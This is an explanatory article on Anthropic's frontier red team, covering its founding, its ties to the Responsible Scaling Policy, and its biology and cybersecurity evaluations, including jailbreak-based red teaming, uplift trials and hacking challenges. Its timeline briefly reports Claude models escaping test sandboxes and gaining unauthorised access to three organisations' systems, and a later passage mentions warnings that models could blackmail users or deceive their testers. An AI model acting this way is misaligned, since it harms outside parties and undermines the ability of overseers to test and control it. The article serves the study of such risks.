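# Anthropic's frontier red team: its origin, mandate and staffing

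## What is Anthropic's frontier red team?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, reason and produce code. They can also operate other software.

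The frontier red team is the research group at Anthropic that studies what the company's most advanced models could do if people misused them or if the models acted on their own, and publishes its findings. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. The team dates from 2022. In late November 2026, Anthropic described its mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them".

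Evidence means test results that people outside the team can act on, whether executives deciding on a release or officials deciding on a rule. A prototype defence is an early working version of a protection. A recent example is OSS Scanner, which looks for security flaws in open-source software (code anyone may read and reuse) for projects that opt in. The "coordination" in the mission statement depends on rival companies and governments responding to the evidence, which the team has no power to make them do.

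Anthropic now lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. In 2025, it listed biosecurity instead of national security on the team's blog. The company's safety policy still requires it to assess the danger of biological weapons, so the change of wording doesn't mean that the work on biology has ended.

### The difference from an ordinary security red team

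The name comes from computer security, where a red team simulates attacks on its own organisation. A bank's red team might send staff fake emails to see who gives away a password, or look for a way into the payment system. If the team succeeds, the bank can fix the weakness before a real thief finds it.

Logan Graham leads the frontier red team. In *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), he explains that red teams usually protect a company from outside attackers, while his is meant to protect society from the company's own models. Its members study how much a model could help someone who meant harm, and which abilities next year's models will have that present ones lack.

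A security red team looks for mistakes, which can usually be fixed. The frontier red team looks for abilities, and paying customers often want those abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Removing one may be impossible or unwelcome, so the team's findings tend to lead to safeguards outside the model, namely filters, limits on who may use it, and precautions against theft. The question about next year, which has no real counterpart in the bank's case, requires a forecast, so the team has to build tests for abilities that no model yet has.

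A company also normally keeps its security red team's findings to itself, whereas Anthropic has charged this team with making its findings public. Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team with the explicit job of finding such risks quickly and telling the world about them. He was describing his own group, and Goldman notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also test their models for dangerous abilities, so his claim that the team is unusual concerns publicity more than testing. Graham still led the team in July 2026, when *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported his warning that AI models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves.

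Two other groups at Anthropic deal with misuse and are easy to confuse with the frontier red team. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the safeguards team writes the rules for using Claude and builds the protections that enforce them, including classifiers, models that read conversations as they happen and flag or block dangerous ones. The threat-intelligence team investigates misuse by real users and bans the accounts it traces. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, it also feeds what it learns back into the company's defences.

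### The terms the team works with

Red teaming a language model means playing the part of someone who wants to misuse it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a project in which biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information out of Claude. They began with a threat model, a written account of which information is dangerous, how a person would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. A single alarming paragraph seldom helps an attacker much, because an attacker needs many correct pieces of information in a row. The specialists also learned to "jailbreak" the model, which means phrasing requests to get around its training to refuse. They found that Claude could sometimes produce accurate, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently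 in most of the areas they studied.

Specialists' time is expensive, and two specialists may disagree, so the team turns what they learn into evaluations, or evals: repeatable, scored tests that it can run again on the next model. Many of the hacking evals are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately insecure system and proves it by finding a hidden code. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the company's newest model, solved about a third of the challenges in Cybench, a public set, within five attempts. A year earlier, the company's best model had solved about 5 per cent. Because the answers to public tests may have been in a model's training text, the team also wrote its own challenges to check that the improvement was real. These figures are now out of date. By March 2026, Anthropic was describing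 its models as able to discover severe security vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have given it poor instructions, no tools and only one try. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation by trying to get the best performance the model can give. Repeated tries alone make a large difference. If a model solves a challenge one time in ten and each try is independent, its chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Tools can matter even more. In 2025 the team and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether Claude could find its way around simulated networks of about fifty machines, break in and spread. Claude failed on its own, but when given a set of software tools that cybersecurity researchers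 had built, the same model, without retraining, carried out an attack resembling a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

For this reason, a test result is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's safety policy at first set a fixed amount of computing for elicitation. Since October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard has been to match the effort the company expects from real adversaries. That is a more sensible target, but it depends on a guess about adversaries' resources, which they do not disclose.

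Even a well-elicited score doesn't show whether the model makes any practical difference. A chatbot that recites a textbook adds little if people can find the textbook in a library. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Researchers usually measure it in a trial with two groups.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has ten steps and an error in any step makes the whole attempt fail. Twenty novices with only the internet get 4 steps right on average. Twenty others who also have the model average 6. The uplift is 2 steps, an improvement of 50 per cent. If all the steps are equally hard and independent of one another, a novice's chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.4¹⁰, roughly 1 in 10,000, to 0.6¹⁰, roughly 1 in 165. The model makes success about 58 times as likely by that measure, but more than 99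 in 100 novices who use it would still fail. A tester could honestly report the trial as a modest improvement, an enormous one, or a near-total failure, so it matters which measure a report of "uplift" uses.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported small experiments in which participants with access to Claude tended to write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than participants with only the internet. Even the best plan written with Claude contained critical mistakes that would have led to failure in practice. The trials had few participants and tested only written plans, so they provide little evidence about what the same people could have done in a laboratory.

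Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. The traditional example is nuclear physics, which underlies power stations but can also inform the design of weapons. An example closer to the team's work is finding vulnerabilities in software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), the team used Claude to scan the Firefox web browser's code for vulnerabilities, and later tested whether it could develop ways to exploit the ones it found. Finding vulnerabilities helps Firefox's developers fix them, but it is also the first step for a criminal who wants to exploit them.

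Besides uplift, the team studies autonomy, which is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without a person's help. Its most approachable study of autonomy is Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as the most important long task. It sets a threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a company's models improve their successors, dangerous abilities might arrive faster than the company can test for them.

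### The Responsible Scaling Policy and AI Safety Levels

That policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It sets out how the team's results feed into the company's decisions. The RSP names capability thresholds, points at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Because this threshold depends on uplift, the company can only find out whether a model has reached it by testing.

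An AI Safety Level (ASL) sets how strictly Anthropic must guard a model against theft and misuse. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was the first model the company released under ASL-3. Goldman reports that the frontier red team's assessments led to the decision, which Anthropic described as a "precautionary and provisional action". Under ASL-3, Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy to steal the model. It also added safeguards to stop the model from answering questions that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

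Older descriptions of the policy can mislead because its terms have changed. "ASL" at first referred to both models and their protections, but since October 2024 it has referred only to the protections. How binding the policy is has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

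Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't, because a careful developer who stops while others carry on may let the least careful developers set the pace. It keeps the ASLs as names for protections already in use, but no longer defines future levels by a list of required controls. For more capable models, it prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is under control. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

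### Timeline

- 2022: Logan Graham helps to found the team.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic publishes findings from its red teaming in biology and announces that it is building up a team for the work.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and in August, by Goldman's account, the team launches its own blog, Red.
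- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces the Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.
- 11 March 2026: Anthropic announces the Anthropic Institute, a unit under its co-founder Jack Clark that brings the frontier red team together with the company's societal-impacts and economic research teams.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.
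- November 2026: The team's page lists 38 articles, among them work in which the team used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries.

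## How and when did the team begin?

Logan Graham advised the British prime minister on artificial intelligence and technology until July 2022. According to a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report, he pitched the idea of the team to Anthropic, joined the company part-time in 2022, and then took a full-time job building the team.

Anthropic already did another kind of red teaming, in which it paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to provoke its models into bad behaviour. Testing for dangers to national security needed specialists. Crowdworkers can recognise an insulting reply, but few could judge whether a page of microbiology is correct, and an incorrect page is of little use to an attacker.

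Graham writes in his CV that he designed and built the "first" system for testing whether the most advanced models might threaten national security. Others were testing for different dangers at about the same time. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, written in October 2023, reports that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had by then tested the company's models for the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down.

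### The biology project of 2023

Anthropic treated biology as a test project that it hoped would produce a method it could repeat in other fields. It sought expertise from Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity firm. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, describes the work. Gryphon had worked with developers of language models since February 2023, and Anthropic had originally approached the firm. In its post of 26 July 2023, Anthropic mentioned only "top biosecurity experts". Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified them as experts from Gryphon.

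The specialists spent 150-odd hours on the study, or about four weeks' work for one person. That made it a small study, but it still took more than the 100 hours Anthropic thought such a project needed.

Anthropic gave the specialists a separate, secure interface to Claude, without the monitoring and enforcement tools it applied to ordinary users. They wanted to know what the model could do, and with those tools running they might instead have measured how well Anthropic catches suspicious customers. They still had to learn to jailbreak Claude, so it had evidently kept some of its training to refuse.

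Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that he wasn't particularly worried about frightening answers that anyone could find with a search engine, and that they distracted people from the real danger. The project focused on the steps an attacker cannot look up. Some of the knowledge those steps require is scattered across many textbooks. Some, such as how to tell what went wrong when a procedure fails, isn't in any textbook because laboratory workers learn it by experience. A model would become dangerous if it could supply these missing pieces reliably throughout a long process.

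Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary in quality, and the testers asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. They also made many mistakes and invented some answers. A Gryphon staff member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic found that the models could help with common problems in that work at a postdoctoral level. Casagrande was by then working with several developers and reported the results for leading models together, so it isn't clear which results apply to Claude.

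Anthropic was more guarded in its own summary. Expert-level answers were infrequent in most areas but common in some. Larger models did better, and the company expected software tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast. Amodei said on the podcast that the models mostly couldn't yet supply the missing pieces, and that when they could, they sometimes still made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

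### The forecast of two to three years

Anthropic worried more about the next models than the current ones, based on a comparison with older models. Gryphon and the developers tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Repeating questions this often matters when correct answers are rare. If a model gets a question right one time in twenty, ten tries will produce no correct answer about 60 per cent of the time. Ten thousand tries will produce about 500, enough to distinguish that model from one that is right one time in twenty-five.

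The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that if Gryphon had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low. A year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be on the market.

Anthropic projected that the danger could become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more". In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) to the US Senate, Amodei called this a "straightforward extrapolation". He saw a substantial risk that models would by then be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless companies put safeguards in place. On the podcast he was less definite, saying it "could be 50-50". The comparison Casagrande described covered about a year, a short base for a forecast of two to three years.

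Some biosecurity specialists doubted that models' progress in answering questions would translate into an ability to help make weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that people tend to assume that new technologies develop linearly. Her research found that each stage of making a weapon required different, highly trained people, and she argued that a model cannot replicate the practical knowledge gained from working in a laboratory.

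Amodei agreed that a lack of this kind of knowledge held attackers back, but he thought a model could put some of it into words and that Claude had begun to do so. The 2023 project could not settle the matter because it tested the model's answers and nobody tried to act on them. Casagrande conceded that his red teaming did not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

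The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made an early attempt at that second comparison, with Gryphon's help. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In December 2023 Casagrande gave a preliminary result: the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but not on the science. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, 12 teams spent 80 hours each on their plans, and RAND's final result showed no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's view that the effect in 2023 was small. RAND tested the models of that time, so its result has little bearing on the forecast.

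### What had happened by 2025

The forecast covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security. Later that year it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, almost exactly two years after Anthropic made its forecast. It decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, as highly capable in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

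By the start of the period, Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer willing to assume that their models were safe in this respect. Anthropic's forecast had held up fairly well, given that its models were unreliable on most of the hard steps when it was made. But Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 precautionary, and OpenAI warned only that its model might raise the risk. Neither company had shown that a model could fill in all the missing pieces for someone without training. In September 2025, Anthropic was still making the case for concern in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

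The forecast is also hard to check because it was conditional. Anthropic was predicting what would happen without safeguards, but both companies released their models with safeguards, so the absence of a large AI-assisted attack doesn't refute the forecast. The companies' decisions don't fully confirm it either, because each company was judging its own products.

### The two protections

Anthropic reported in 2023 that two protections had worked in the biology project. First, it used constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, to make Claude better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and harmful answers became less common. Second, it added a classifier-based filter. An attacker needs a whole chain of correct answers, so a filter can be useful even if it misses some of them. By late July, Anthropic had put both protections into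 its public model.

The company gave no figures, so its own claim is the only evidence of how large the improvement was. This kind of training also leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, which is "just taught not to output" it, as Amodei said on the podcast. He admitted in the same interview that a state would succeed in stealing Claude's weights if it made that its top priority. A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic also warned that if other developers released capable enough models for anyone to download, attackers might get what they needed by adapting those.

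Gryphon later did a second project for Anthropic, on misuse of biology beyond weapons. It held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the scenarios most important to prevent, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them.

### The politics of July 2023

Anthropic published its findings in a week when the US government was paying close attention to AI. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks including those to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and to share information across the industry.

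In a June comment to the US government, Anthropic had asked for external red teaming to be mandatory, and it later said it had advocated for the White House commitments as well as joining them. Its biology project was therefore also an early example of the testing it wanted governments to require of everyone.

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July. He divided the risks of AI into short-term risks such as bias and misinformation, medium-term risks two to three years away, and long-term risks from systems that might escape human control. He asked the senators to focus on the medium term, and his main evidence was the biology study. Kasperowicz reported in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (2023) that Amodei called this prospect "a grave threat to U.S. national security" and told the senators that "private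 action is not enough".

He asked that the United States keep advanced chips and AI models away from hostile actors, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and pay for research into better tests, because the existing ones were immature. He accepted that strict testing might slow AI development substantially.

The senators had to take much of this on trust. Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more. He said the officials and private researchers Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Their reaction shows that the briefings were persuasive, but outsiders still could not check the findings. There is good reason to withhold the details of a study like this one, but doing so makes its strongest claims the hardest to verify.

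In 2023, Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a meeting with White House officials, in a briefing separate from Anthropic's project. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, which a chatbot had helped to choose. An article carried by the MIT Media Lab, apparently about the same box, says that the chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt questioned it.

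On 26 July, the day after the testimony, Anthropic published its account of the biology project and announced that it was building up a research team for "frontier threats red teaming". It wanted technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that advertises jobs at the companies it backs, posted an advertisement with the same date, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2023). It listed biosecurity, cybersecurity and deception by models as subjects for the new team, which would "hunt and mitigate extreme risks from future models".

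### Why Anthropic chose national security

Anthropic gave practical reasons for starting the work with national security. People in that field had long experience of working out how an attacker might proceed, and could help write threat models and tests. Governments were also used to the subject, so Anthropic thought it a natural area for them to work with AI companies. The testing produced sensitive information, which a company would need trusted partners and strong security to handle.

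Anthropic also believed that models were showing only the first signs of danger, which left time to measure and reduce the risks before the next generation arrived. Amodei told the Senate that national security should have "top priority in testing" because its risks were severe and near-term.

Anthropic also had a longer-term reason. It expected the same procedure to be useful later against dangers such as a model that deceives its developers. In each case a developer has to decide which abilities a future model should not have, find a way to measure them, and prepare a response. Amodei made a similar argument in his testimony, saying that distant risks were too abstract to make policy about directly and that more immediate ones could "serve as practice".

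The analogy has limits because experience with biology tests offers less help when a model may be able to spoil the test by deceiving its testers. Biology tests deal with human attackers, and their questions have correct answers that an expert can check.

Anthropic began trialling a process for reporting such risks, and ways to reduce them, to other AI companies and to government. It also called for new, impartial organisations to carry out national security testing, because it did not think developers and governments should be the only ones doing it.

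### Did the team begin in 2022 or 2023?

Graham says he has led the frontier red team since November 2022, and Goldman says he helped found it that year. Anthropic gave a different account in the autumn of 2023, when the British government asked leading AI companies about their safety policies. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, part of its answer, the company wrote that a member of its technical staff, a former British government official, was leading the work and launching "a new research team" to speed it up. The description fits Graham, though Anthropic did not name him. According to *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), Anthropic had given the same answers in a letter dated 5 October 2023. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced the companies' replies on 27 October.

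The answer to the British government is the better evidence about the team, because Anthropic wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to make its efforts look less advanced than they were. In it, Anthropic also named six established teams researching safety and related subjects, and placed the red-teaming work outside all of them. This is consistent with the July announcement, in which Anthropic was still recruiting.

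Graham's dates fit that account if they refer to his own work. People often list their current job title on a CV for their whole time with an employer, and he may have done the same. The July 2023 job advertisement does not establish when the name came into use, since an employer can change a listing's title after posting it.

Most likely, Graham started the work at Anthropic in 2022, ran the biology project with outside specialists from about February 2023, and began recruiting a team in July. He was still setting it up in October. "Founded in 2022" fairly describes the effort he led, but there is no good evidence of a staffed research team before the second half of 2023.

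## What does the team test for, and how?

By early 2025 the team had small sub-teams for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy, the areas in which it expected models to develop their most important abilities. According to one member's recruiting post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (2025), each sub-team works out how a model could cause a catastrophe in its field and which abilities the model would need. It then builds tests for those abilities, runs them on current models and tries to predict when later models will pass.

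Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, shows the method in detail. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks when it releases the model. The scores in this one are out of date because Claude models have improved a great deal since, but Anthropic gave many of its thresholds along with the scores, so readers can see which results would have alarmed the company. The frontier red team wrote the capability report behind the card. In summaries of its 2026 tests, Anthropic credits the company as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the later testing the team did.

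### From a threat to a score

The team starts with a threat model. For biology, it imagined a determined attacker with a basic technical education who wants to cause something on the scale of a pandemic. Such an attack takes many steps, most of which need knowledge and practical skill and can easily go wrong. The team looked for bottlenecks, the steps most likely to stop the attacker, to decide which of a model's abilities are worth measuring. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger.

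The team then writes tests with experts in the field. In 2025 its partners included the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Deloitte and, for hacking, the security company Pattern Labs. The team's engineers also build sandboxes, computer environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world, so that a model can carry out an attack without harming anyone.

Most of the tests are "rule-out" tests. The team picks a task that any dangerous model would be able to do. If a model fails, the team can rule out the danger, but a pass proves much less. Anthropic wrote of its AI research tests that a model that failed most of them probably couldn't speed up research much, but that a high score wasn't necessarily direct evidence that it could. Once the best models all score near the top, a test is saturated. The team can no longer use it to rule out danger or distinguish between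 those models, and needs a harder one.

Anthropic sets thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In one long virology exercise, a score below 50 per cent counted as evidence that a model didn't need ASL-3 protections, and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that it did. Scores in between called for more tests.

The team next tried to draw out the models' full abilities, a step called elicitation. Where it could, it tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards against harmful answers, because a model that refuses to answer can appear not to know the answer. It gave the models software tools, let them reason at length before answering, and rewrote its instructions after studying where the models had failed. It also tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different points in training. Some were better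 at biology, others at hacking or autonomous work. The team reported to Anthropic's leaders the highest score that any snapshot had achieved, which may overstate what a single version can do but is safer than understating it.

To interpret a model's scores, Anthropic also compares them with human performance. For a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it collected answers from people with general science degrees, degrees in the relevant field, or doctorates in that field. For hacking challenges, it estimated how many hours a human expert would need. In its work on weapons, it measured a model's help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed date matters because if everyone in the comparison group used last year's AI model, each new model would seem to add only a little.

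The last step, judging what the score means for real harm, depends most on opinion. Anthropic said in the card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translated into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which can combine these uncertainties without removing them.

### Biology

SecureBio's troubleshooting test (VCT) tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in virology experiments, using images as well as text. In the version Anthropic used, each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed one time in 32.

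In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from scoring below world-class virologists on a virology test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. The comparison was demanding because the scientists had answered questions within their own specialities, as Anthropic explained that September. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor scored about the same, both above the human baseline, so the test could no longer rule out expert-level knowledge.

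The team also used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of skills useful in a laboratory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than human experts at planning how to clone DNA. It came close to them at understanding laboratory protocols and at manipulating DNA and protein sequences, but did worse at reading scientific figures. The model had not reached Anthropic's threshold, which was human-level performance in all four parts, but Anthropic declared the test saturated and stopped accepting scores on it as grounds for ruling out danger.

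Harder tests were less conclusive. Claude outperformed experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the threshold of 27. The long virology exercise had 13 linked tasks, including designing a workflow and laboratory protocols. Claude scored 69.7 per cent, which was in the inconclusive range.

#### Trials with people

To find out whether this knowledge would help anyone, Anthropic ran controlled trials with some of its own staff and with people from Sepal AI, an outside firm. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

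In the Sepal group, people with only the internet scored 24 per cent on average and people with Claude scored 50 per cent. Among Anthropic's staff, the averages were 27 and 57 per cent. The uplift was about 2.1 times in both groups. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 80 per cent with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. It had also estimated that the risk would be acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less in a realistic trial, and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk.

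Scores could not exceed 100 per cent, which limited the uplift this trial could measure. The internet-only group averaged 24 per cent, so a fivefold uplift would have required an average of 120 per cent. The 2.8 figure was usable because it corresponds to averages of about 67 per cent in the Sepal group and 76 per cent among staff.

One staff member with access to Claude scored 91 per cent. The grading rewarded people for how much they got right, but even the best plan contained critical failures, which would have ruined a real attempt. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found that it was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made critical errors.

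Anthropic repeated the trial with the Claude 4 models and reported in September 2025 that participants with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet. Their plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures. This is stronger evidence of uplift than the earlier trial gave, though it still concerns only written plans.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight participants and fairly basic procedures, and found no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical know-how may be less of a barrier than many experts think. The trial was too small and its procedures too basic to establish that, and in September 2025 Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model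 Forum, an industry body.

#### The results in 2026

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so testing now focuses on ruling out CB-2.

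The results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card in April 2026, show how far the older tests had fallen behind. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that in 2025 would have pointed to ASL-3. More than a dozen experts questioned the model and gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4, finding that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.

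Trials with people still showed weaknesses. Virology protocols that participants wrote with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. The newer Opus model may have done worse than the older one because of chance differences between small groups. In another trial, built around a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help.

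By June, Anthropic called its finding that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September, again with some uncertainty. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.) The tests in 2025 included multiple-choice questions. The automated tests for CB-2 now include research problems, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting how well the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package their contents.

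The newest results, quoted in Mowshowitz's system card commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), come from a November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 people who worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of the 16 who worked on one about rare-earth elements thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5.

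The participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so by that estimate the model saved them about 13 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating a small variation on existing work as a new idea. The model's speed is of limited help when the plans are infeasible, but that speed could quickly become dangerous if a later model had better judgement.

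Mowshowitz accepts that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have reached that threshold. He also doubts that this method would give warning before a model reached it. In September an outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, objected that the company's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on people's assessments of the model's judgement and ideas, and that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The critique also raised the suspicion that elicitation was weak in one automated test, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

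### Cybersecurity

In 2025 the team's main worry about hacking was that Claude would let unskilled attackers who didn't work for a government carry out more attacks, or more destructive ones. Anthropic wasn't sure this would be catastrophic, and used the tests partly to track how fast Claude's hacking ability was growing.

In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of InterCode's cybersecurity challenges, designed for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. That left little room to measure further improvement with InterCode. The team's March 2025 progress report compared the change to going from a high-school student's level to an undergraduate's.

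Scores on Cybench, a harder public set, rose from about 5 per cent to about a third in a year. Most of that improvement came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since it solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once and its predecessor had already solved 14.

For its own assessment, the team relied more on challenges that outside specialists had written or selected. It rated a challenge easy if an expert would need less than three hours to solve it, and medium if an expert would need three to five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had up to 30 tries at most of them, and up to five at the large networks in the last row.

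| Type of challenge | What the model had to do | Easy ones solved | Medium ones solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Break into a web application | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | Exploit a weakness in encryption | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Remote servers | Find and exploit a flaw in a server's software | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a program does without its source code | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
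| Networks | Move through several connected machines | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Large networks, with a toolkit | Steal data from a network of 25 to 50 machines | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

In total, the model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. Its predecessor had solved 11 easy challenges and 2 medium ones. The team didn't run the hardest challenges because the model had done too poorly on the medium ones.

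A model that could solve a challenge one time in ten would have only about a 4 per cent chance of failing thirty independent tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's zero scores on the network challenges are therefore fairly good evidence that it could not chain the steps of an attack together by itself.

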